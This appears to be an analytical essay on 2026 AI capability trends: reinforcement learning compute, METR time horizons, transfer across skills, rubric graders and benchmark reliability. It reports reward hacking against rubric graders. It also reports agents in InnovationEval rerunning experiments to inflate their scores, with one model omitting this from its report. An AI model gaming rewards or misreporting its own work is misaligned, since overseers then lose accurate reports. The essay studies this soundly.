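A forecast from early 2026 applied this reasoning to METR's time horizons. These horizons had once doubled about every seven months, but in 2024 and 2025 they doubled about every three and a half months, growing roughly tenfold a year. According to the forecast, growth sped up largely because companies were scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base. The forecast was that growth would start slowing in 2026 and return to the seven-month pace in 2027.

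The clearest recent figures on reinforcement learning's share of computing power come from Cursor. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, reports that Cursor increased reinforcement learning 20-fold for Composer 1.5 and used more computing power for this later training than the base model had needed. For Composer 2.5, Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that 85% of the computing power went to Cursor's own training. Creeta, in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, traces the number to a launch graphic and says it includes additional training as well as reinforcement learning, so the share for reinforcement learning alone must be lower. Cursor also builds on Moonshot's base model, so its use of computing power may not resemble that of companies that train their own.

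Those companies publish little about how they divide computing power between imitation and reinforcement learning. Ord guessed in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to spending as much on reinforcement learning as on imitation, and *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes the leading companies as "laser focused" on scaling it up. Estimates differ widely even for DeepSeek, which has been unusually open. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero at 3.75% of the computing power for imitation, while Epoch AI put it at about 20% for R1. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently, so its share of the cost is probably larger than its share of the calculations. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5–20% of a chip's maximum speed, compared with 15–35% for imitation.

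METR's measurements showed no clear slowdown by November 2026. In the 15 months after GPT-5's release in August 2025, the time horizon of the newest models rose from just over two hours to about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about 17-fold, or close to tenfold a year.

This is evidence against the forecast that growth would start slowing in 2026, but it doesn't show that returns to reinforcement learning haven't fallen. Better training methods, stronger base models or larger total budgets could have offset a drop in those returns. The largest companies may also have had more room to grow than Ord and Epoch AI assumed. The year 2027 will be a better test, because under the forecast time horizons will by then be growing only about threefold a year.

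## Do skills that cannot be checked automatically gain from training on skills that can?

A program can score most of METR's tasks, so METR's time horizons are weak evidence about how well AI can give legal advice or write short stories. If reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming also improves that kind of work, a forecaster can expect all skills to improve more or less together. If it improves that work only a little, skills that cannot be checked automatically will improve only as fast as imitation and substitute rewards allow.

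Comparing finished models can't show whether training on automatically checkable skills improves other skills, because models trained with a verifier and models trained with a reward model have usually also been trained on different prompts. Yin and colleagues varied the prompts and the reward separately.

### A controlled comparison

Most of their runs started from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model and used 5,000 prompts. These were competition mathematics problems, web questions (mostly on science and engineering), or chat requests, such as one for affordable accommodation in Hong Kong. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model, and the training algorithm stayed the same throughout.

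The table gives scores on MATH500, HumanEval (programming problems), and AlpacaEval 2. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares the tested model's responses to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, corrected for response length.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
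| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Every kind of training improved mathematics by a similar amount, but the AlpacaEval scores varied by a factor of two. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score by 26 points, a little under half of the 57 points gained by training on chat with a reward model. More training on verifiable tasks doesn't seem to close the gap. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3.

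Even the 26 points may overstate the transfer. On Arena-Hard, another set of chat tasks, a quarter of the base model's responses hit the length limit, but only about 3% did after mathematics training. A model that learns to finish its answers will win more comparisons even if its advice is no better. Yin and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that already followed instructions. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score by only 2.5 points, from 20.8 to 23.3, while training on chat with a reward model raised it by 14.3.

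The size of the gap depends on the judge. Qwen2-72B, which produced the scores in the table, put the chat-trained model 31 points ahead of the mathematics-trained one. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same responses, the chat-trained model led by 13 points (21.9 to 8.9). No people judged the responses. The reward model was trained to predict human preferences, and the judges may favour some of the same features whether or not they help users. Length may be one of these features, since the chat-trained model's typical AlpacaEval response was about two-thirds longer than the mathematics-trained model's. But on Arena-Hard, the gap remained after correcting for length and formatting.

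Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, also found limited transfer. On chat and creative writing, well-known models trained to reason about mathematics scored 10 to 25 points lower on average than models of similar size trained on real user requests with a reward model. This comparison is less controlled, because the models differed in much more than the reward. A more informative result is that having the model reason at length before it answered, as models trained with RLVR do, added 3 to 7 points on chat tests when the reward model scored the final response. Long reasoning therefore helps with open-ended requests, but a model that has learned it from mathematics doesn't automatically use it well on them.

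Training without an answer key can also transfer. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI added a small share of conversations that tested traits such as honesty and openness to correction to an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run. The resulting model did better than a baseline with the same computing power on 44 of 53 other evaluations. Training on these traits only in health conversations improved results on tests of deception and reward hacking outside health. Most of these evaluations measure how a model tends to behave, though, and changing that may be much easier than teaching it a new ability.

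### Does mathematics need a verifier?

The MATH500 scores do not fit the verifiability hypothesis well. Only about 220 of the 5,000 chat prompts (4.4%) were about mathematics, and the reward model had no reference answers. Yet chat training reached 79.2 on MATH500, compared with 79.8 for training on mathematics with a verifier. Two runs that differed only in random seed were 2 points apart, so the two results are effectively equal.

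Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may itself give correct reasoning higher scores, since people tend to prefer correct answers. Another possible explanation is that the base model could already do most of this mathematics and almost any sensible training would have brought out that ability. Random rewards had added 21 points to another Qwen model's MATH500 score. The effect of adding prompts also fits this second explanation. Training on 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score to 76.4, well over half of the full gain, whereas the AlpacaEval score kept rising, from 34.8 with 1,000 prompts to 61.2 with 5,000. A run with random rewards would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the study didn't include one. The Llama results don't help much either, because no reward raised that model's MATH500 score by more than about 4 points.

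On the harder problems of AIME, training on mathematics with a verifier did not consistently beat training on chat with a reward model. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 14.3% after the mathematics training and 11.7% after the chat training, while an 8-billion-parameter model scored 13.5% and 15.7%.

These runs were also very short, at 20 to 27 GPU-hours each, compared with 100,000 for the longest run by Khatri and colleagues. Responses could not exceed 3,072 tokens, which leaves little room for the long reasoning that DeepSeek-R1-Zero developed. Longer training would also have given the model more opportunity for reward hacking. The experiment therefore shows that performance in mathematics can start improving without a verifier, but not that a reward model could have produced a gain as large as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's on AIME.

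The row that mixes mathematics and chat may be the most useful in the table for forecasting. Training on the mix kept nearly all of the mathematical gain and most of the conversational gain. A developer that can reward open-ended work directly doesn't have to rely on transfer, so gains on that work depend heavily on how good those rewards are.

### Rubrics and grading models

Developers of large models already use such rewards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing the usual reward model with rubrics and using the model being trained as the grader, which reasons about each response before scoring it. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports using programs to check code and logic, and a grading model to compare answers to requests that cannot be checked automatically with a fixed reference response. For research reports, another grader marked each rubric criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied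 or unsatisfied.

*Rubrics as Rewards* offers a direct comparison with imitation. Its researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 medical conversations from HealthBench, a test with criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reward: a grade from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Reward: a grade from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
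| Reward: a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Reward: a rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Reward: a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Adding a reference answer or a rubric raised the plain grade by about 8 points, and adding both raised it by 12. Both supply outside knowledge of what a good answer contains, as an answer key does for a verifier in mathematics. Rubrics are therefore easier to extend to medicine or law, where experts can write down much of what they want, than to fiction.

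### How good does the grader have to be?

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, from September 2026, estimates that grading 1,000 medical responses costs $133 with Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model, and 45 cents with Gemma 4 26B, a small open model. To test whether more expensive graders produce better models, the researchers trained Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks, using a range of graders. Three leading models then scored the results.

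An 8-billion-parameter model trained with Gemma 4 26B as grader scored 0.45 on the medical tasks, compared with 0.46 when the grader was the much more expensive Grok 4.20. Averaged over all the tasks, models trained with Gemma came within 1 point of the best result and captured 95% of the available improvement. A still cheaper way of choosing the grader captured 82% on average, but only 46% on one medical test. A grader's agreement with the leading models only imperfectly predicted how well it would train another model. GPT-oss 20B agreed with them more often than Grok did, but the model trained with it scored only 0.37.

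Training with a weak grader left the smallest Qwen model worse than before, and so did training the 8-billion-parameter model with an untrained copy of itself as the grader. The researchers picked out Gemma after seeing the results. They never trained a model with any of the three most expensive graders, so they can't say how much better that would have been.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. At regular intervals during training, they asked a panel of three leading models to check the criteria that the grader had just begun to mark as met. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. The grader's scores kept rising, but the trained model's performance on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter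 of its gain by step 450. In the most common error, a criterion had two requirements and the grader accepted a response that met only one. For example, a rubric might ask for a drug's dose and its main risk, and the response might give only the dose.

With a stronger grader, GPT-oss 120B, the panel rejected only 15–21% of the newly credited medical criteria, and that share didn't grow. But no grader could fix a flaw in the rubrics, which mostly rewarded the presence of particular content, so adding more was a good way to score. After training, the responses were more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and more long-winded. Judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained model, but those who saw only the responses preferred the model from before training.

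The cheap-verifier study couldn't have detected this, because the three leading models it used as judges also scored the trained models with rubrics. Its finding is encouraging for developers who trust their rubrics, but it is weaker evidence that the trained models gave better advice.

### Keeping a model improving at fiction

Creative writing is a harder case than medicine. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that models optimised without a verifier tend to drift towards fluent but poor prose, and describes an attempt to learn a reward that recognises expert writing. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, instead relied on good stories often being easier to recognise than to write. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote several stories, compared every pair and chose a winner, GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to a single attempt. The advantage grew with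 the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model.

They turned this into a reward with a frozen copy of the model as the judge:

1. The model writes a group of stories from the same prompt.
2. The judge compares each pair on one criterion, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. A story that beats five of seven others gets 0.71.
3. After every 100 training steps, the researchers add a new criterion. It gets half of the total weight, and the older criteria share the other half.

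Changing the rubric's criteria gives the model less time to learn to exploit any one of them. With a fixed rubric, improvement stopped after a few hundred steps, and GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's 57.5% of the time. With the changing rubric, the model was still improving after 1,000 steps and won 73.9% of the comparisons. Human readers preferred its stories 70.5% of the time. The human result matters more because the model could not have learned to exploit these readers' judgments during training.

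This also qualifies the earlier finding that a model failed when it graded itself. Comparing two responses is easier than scoring each one, and the judge here considered one criterion at a time.

### Rewarding a predicted result

Some work has a clear measure of success that costs too much to use thousands of times. In language model research, for example, testing a proposed change to a training method means training a model with it. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such test takes about 45 GPU-hours for a small model. Reinforcement learning might need scores for 25,600 proposals, which would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million.

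In October 2026, the researchers published a way around this. A separate language model reads the records of 100 real experiments and predicts how much each new proposal would lower a model's loss, and that prediction is used as the reward. From time to time, they run the proposals with the highest predicted gains and add the real results to the records. Training on old forecasting questions doesn't need this step, because the outcomes are already known.

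On tasks held out from training, proposals from the untrained Qwen3.8-27B raised the loss of ordinary language models by 0.008 bits per byte on average. After training, its proposals lowered the loss by 0.017, while those from OpenAI's GPT-6-sol lowered it by 0.0065. Fine-tuning the same Qwen model to imitate 300 experimental records did not help, since its proposals then raised the loss by 0.012, but 300 is a very small number of examples.

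The method reduces the number of real experiments needed, but it can't do without them. When the researchers never updated the records, the predictor eventually ranked new proposals worse than chance, because training had steered the model towards proposals whose value the predictor overestimated. The method suits tasks where each check takes a lot of time or resources. It can't be used for a short story or a philosophical theory, because no measured result can correct the predictor.

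### Anthropic and Ord on where unchecked skills will level off

In June 2026, Anthropic and Toby Ord took different positions on how far skills that can't be checked automatically will improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls a stall in progress unlikely because every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality, "has so far followed the same curve". It also says that the curve may turn out to be S-shaped, and that more data and computing power may not produce judgment about which research to pursue. This is more limited than the view reported as Anthropic's, that all the skills it tracks are rising together. Ord expects skills that can't be checked to level off lower than skills that can.

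Anthropic's evidence on skills that are harder to check comes from its own staff's work with its models. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The company also asked its models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

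Claude models did the judging in both cases. The tasks are also close to programming, which developers train heavily using verifiers. In Anthropic's example of an open-ended task, Claude had to find out why thousands of training jobs were crashing, and anyone can see whether the crashes stop. One would expect skills to transfer to such closely related tasks, so progress on them is little evidence about persuasion or fiction. The rises from 26% to 76% and from 51% to 64% also don't show that the two skills are growing at the same rate.

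Anthropic could be right about the past and Ord about the future. Take the earlier example of an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 60%, and compare it with a second skill that also starts at 20% but has a ceiling of 90% and a midpoint of 1,750 GPU-hours instead of 1,000:

| GPU-hours | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 60% | 23.6% | 40.0% | 56.4% | 59.6% |
| Ceiling of 90% | 23.8% | 45.5% | 79.6% | 88.8% |

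Nobody could tell them apart at 100 GPU-hours. Motwani and colleagues write that the gap between open-ended and checkable skills has already widened. Measurements of the leading models can test this claim.

The small experiments support Ord most clearly for skills that receive no reward of their own, since the AlpacaEval scores of models trained with a verifier stayed near 30 even with 46 times as many prompts. For skills that developers reward directly, the ceiling seems to depend on the grader and the rubric, and both can improve. Better models make better graders, and Motwani and colleagues raised the ceiling for fiction without new data. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that an improved grader still can't penalise a fault its rubric leaves out, so a lower ceiling is most likely where people can't write down what they want.

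## Which skills have advanced fastest, and how far can the measurements be trusted?

Motwani and colleagues claim that checkable skills have pulled ahead, which is true only if those skills sped up and other skills sped up less or not at all. The evidence for the speed-up is good. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that progress on three of four measures became much faster after reasoning models arrived in 2024. Showing that other skills lagged is much harder, because hardly anyone has measured them in the same way for long enough.

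### Epoch AI's four measures

Epoch AI followed these measures:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.
- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale, so that steady doubling makes a straight line.
- A mathematics index, which Epoch AI built from tests ranging from competition problems to FrontierMath.
- An index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

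Models released years apart have rarely taken the same tests. To put them on one scale, Epoch AI estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, using the formula

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, a model one unit stronger has a 73% chance, and a model two units stronger has an 88% chance.

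Epoch AI then fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that rises to infinity on a particular date. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and the rest. A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted results that weren't used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early models, compared its predictions with the next six months of results, added one more model and repeated the process. The main conclusions held when Epoch AI prepared the data in different ways, for example by including only record-setting models.

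A pair of trend lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, and after that they improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact speed-up is uncertain. The cause is also uncertain, because over the same few months companies increased their use of reinforcement learning, used more computing power for each answer and had models write out their reasoning. The timing fits the verifiability hypothesis, but it doesn't separate the effect of verifiers from the effects of the other changes.

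WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Yet it is scored automatically, by measuring how accurately the model's code classifies examples. Epoch AI suggests progress didn't accelerate because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. If so, faster progress requires developers to train on similar tasks as well as a way to check the results, as Karpathy's revised formula implies. But the index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so it could have missed a real change. *WeirdML Time Horizons* also found that one curve fits results from June 2023 to February 2026, but this adds little independent support because it uses the same test and relies on language models' estimates of how long people would need for each task.

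ECI scores have kept rising since April. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, compared with 150 for GPT-5. The new record was above the trend for earlier reasoning models.

### METR's judgment tasks

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Faisal, the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, about twice as fast as before 2024. This speed-up is close to the low end of the range that Epoch AI found.

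The update also includes tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers rated the designs. Reports of the result conflict. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, states that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work.

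These statements are compatible only if a design can get a borderline rating without being useful to the staff. Both imply that the best models were, at most, close to the minimum standard. The models had also improved noticeably in a year, which matters more for a question about growth. But nobody can say whether going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is faster or slower progress than a tenfold increase in time horizon. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

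METR limits its conclusions about individual models in the same way. It called Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", mainly because of a strong result on one task and information from Anthropic, but thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research (METR, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the report, so outside readers can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's broader conclusions.

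### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often AI agents succeeded at the work the company's own researchers gave them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

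These tasks resemble ordinary work more than benchmark tasks do, but researchers chose which ones to delegate. If they learned over those seven months what agents were good at, the success rate would have risen even if the models had not improved. OpenAI acknowledges that its mix of tasks changed.

Success also varied by kind of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding tasks, which involve writing the software that runs a finished model. Tests can check much of this code, for example by comparing its output and speed with an older version's, so verifiability doesn't explain why agents did so much worse at it. The coding tasks may have been harder. Figures for a single period also don't show which skill was growing faster.

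The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgment. When asked about specific ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the imitation stage of GPT-6.2 Astra. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that the agents' judgment is improving.

### Rediscovering a published method

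Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests a whole research project, from the first idea to the final analysis. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe giving Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new way of training a model after it has learned by imitation. The test compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the SDPO paper.

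On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and part of the gain came from rerunning nearly identical experiments. After adjusting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Rerunning an experiment and keeping the best result can make a useless method look good, because training results vary by chance. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. Both models' records show that they recognised the reruns would inflate their scores, but Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't mention them at all.

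InnovationEval had a numerical score, so the poor results can't be due to a lack of any way to check success. They may be partly due to the amount of computation each check takes. Lin and colleagues estimated that testing one proposed change to a small model takes 45 GPU-hours. At that rate, 3,000 GPU-hours would allow about 67 tests, whereas a programming agent can run its unit tests thousands of times. This fits Dwarkesh Patel's argument that a skill must allow a great deal of practice as well as an automatic check.

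The models faced obstacles beyond a shortage of good ideas. GPT-6 Astra had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, and it got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but it still didn't match the original. Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. InnovationEval has used only one paper so far, so it provides little evidence of how fast this ability is growing.

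### Open problems and working exploits

The most striking results of 2026 came in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof line by line. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, many of them with formal versions. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. A proof checker would catch errors of this kind in a fully formalized argument, but here people had to find them.

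Hacking has a similarly clear test of success, because an exploit either works or fails. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model with public weights, built working exploits for six versions of Firefox at about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security patches that hadn't yet reached users.

Results like these show that AI has reached a very high level in fields with good verifiers. They fit the verifiability hypothesis, but at least four other features of AI development and testing could make checkable skills seem to grow faster than others.

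### Benchmarks favour what a program can score

Wei noted that it is difficult for a benchmark to become popular if it is hard to score. METR designed its original tasks to be self-contained and well specified so that a program could score them. When METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores, the agents' measured performance was substantially lower. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

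The same bias affects Epoch AI's analysis. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. But it may have sped up there unnoticed, since no comparable index covers those tasks.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software because METR saw the narrow range of tasks as an important limitation. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the time horizons themselves differed greatly. The similar growth favours the view that general ability drives progress, but only for fields that already had usable benchmarks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

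### Companies train hardest on what pays

Programming is easy to check, but it is also valuable, especially to the companies that build AI. The Rundown AI reports that in October, OpenAI's typical researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. A company that uses coding agents this much would probably work hard to improve them even if programs were harder to test.

Published scores can't show how much progress comes from this effort and how much from verifiability. *How to game the METR plot* points out that developers are trying to improve on the kinds of task METR measures, so a rising time horizon partly reflects their priorities. Of the benchmarks covered here, WeirdML V2 comes closest to a checkable task that companies have neglected. Scores on it haven't accelerated, which suggests that effort matters a great deal.

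### Skills have no common unit

Comparing the growth of two skills requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that no measure of AI ability has this property.

Suppose a model's score on one test rises from 50% to 73%, while its score on another rises from 88% to 97%:

| Way of measuring the gain | First test | Second test |
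|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 23 | 9 |
| Reduction in errors | 46% | 75% |
| Units of ability in Epoch AI's formula (a = 1) | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The first skill grew faster in percentage points, and the second grew faster by the other two measures. Which skill advanced faster therefore depends on the choice of measure, which can't be decided from the data.

Time horizons have the same problem. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. In hours, that gain was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, but it was only about 1.3 doublings, which is fast but unremarkable.

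The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 could already do most of the tasks. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the latest pace. METR later marked all readings above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable, which is one reason the November update added longer tasks.

Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of a single model's horizon. METR had treated the time people need for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with realistic uncertainty about those times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave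 the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short. The data needed to test this isn't public.

Even a reliable doubling time may not describe a steady gain in ability. Fithian found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 takes little added ability, because tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the 26 AI systems studied as tasks that take 30. Leading models had passed through that range by March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes, so some of the apparent speed-up around 2024 could come from the choice of scale.

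Growth in the ECI sped up at about the same time, but the two measures aren't independent. Designers build benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, and the essay argues that this could distort both measures in the same way. Epoch AI's best evidence is less vulnerable to this problem than a comparison between skills would be, because it compares earlier and later progress on one scale. It would still be misleading if the same improvement in ability raised scores more at the top of that scale than lower down.

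### One general factor

As *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* notes, a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the rest. This is why the ECI can summarise benchmark scores in a single number, much as IQ summarises a person's scores on different mental tests, which also tend to rise and fall together. A strong general factor would seem to make c, the improvement that all skills share, the largest term in the formula g = c + a·D + b·V.

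Scores on two skills can be correlated even when the skills grow at different rates. Suppose four successive models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on programming and 20, 25, 30 and 35 on fiction. The scores are perfectly correlated, but programming grew four times as fast. Almost any two skills that improve over time will be correlated across models from different years. A forecaster needs to know whether checkable skills rose faster than the general factor alone would predict.

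Epoch AI found acceleration in three of its four measures, but not in WeirdML V2. If one factor drove all four in the same way throughout, WeirdML V2 should have accelerated too. Its record is short, so this is weak evidence against a purely general explanation. A stronger test would compare skills that have many human examples but no verifier with skills that have a verifier but few examples. The general factor also comes from benchmarks that programs can mostly score, so it may partly reflect the skills that companies train with verifiers.

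### Does real work lag behind the benchmarks?

METR's chart has spread far beyond specialists. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share it often imply that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google contradicts such readings. He compared the companies' internal time horizons with horizons estimated from the same models' ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

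For the leading models of September 2026, Naam's method gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours of human work. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so those internal figures are about 12 and 9 minutes. The gap was also widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

Critics have replied that the ECI may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons. This matters for the size of the gap because Naam compares internal data with an extrapolation instead of a measurement. Others suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, but Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has published less. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that by August Claude was taking the lead on about a quarter of the company's own work on building AI, up from almost none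 six months earlier. That estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings and doesn't measure success on delegated tasks, so it can't show whether Anthropic is far ahead.

Another objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible, which would lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Suppose nobody could do 15% of the tasks, and success on the rest follows METR's curve with β equal to 1. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon would be 75% lower than if every task were possible, and its 50% horizon would be 30% lower.

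OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If the typical task took 2.8 hours in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one, METR's curve gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

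By this calculation, Naam is right that reliability on real work was low and hardly improved. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, where it doubled every 3.6 months. The 80% figures are less certain because they refer to tasks much shorter than any in the two groups, and the changing mix of tasks could have affected all four horizons.

Even at 50%, the gap in level is large, since a 40-hour week is about 18 times as long as 2 hours 15 minutes. Part of this gap may arise because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, which METR thinks probably overstates how long an expert would need. A job that takes a newcomer a week might take someone who knows the code a day or two. Researchers also delegate work with unclear goals and missing context, which METR's original tasks avoided. The benchmark trend therefore seems a fair guide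 to how fast agents are improving at research tasks of a given length, but a poor guide to which tasks a company can hand over without checking the result.

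## What do skills with only one of the two advantages show?

Like METR's tasks, the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate are mostly programming. Programming has both plenty of text to imitate and good verifiers, so it can't show which advantage matters more. The table sorts some skills by how much human writing a model could imitate and by whether a program can check success.

| | A program can check success | No program can check success |
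|---|---|---|
| People have written a lot | Programming, competition mathematics, chess | Fiction, humour |
| People have written little | Formal proofs, ARC-AGI puzzles, rebuilding old games' source code | Designing new tests of AI |

The two hypotheses differ most clearly on whether fiction or formal proof should improve faster. Computer use and chess help test two other factors, how fast a model can practise a skill and whether developers choose to train it.

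### Formal proofs

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a small program accepts it only if each step follows from the ones before, so the verifier is close to perfect. But people have written far less mathematics in Lean than in ordinary language.

miniF2F is a common test made up of competition problems stated in a formal language. In May 2024, DeepSeek's first Prover model proved 46% of them with 64 attempts at each, compared with 23% for GPT-4. Later Prover models reached 63.5% in August 2024 and 88.9% in April 2025, and by July 2025 ByteDance's Seed-Prover had proved nearly all of them. The later models often had many more attempts, so these figures overstate the growth somewhat, but the growth was still very fast for a skill with so few human examples.

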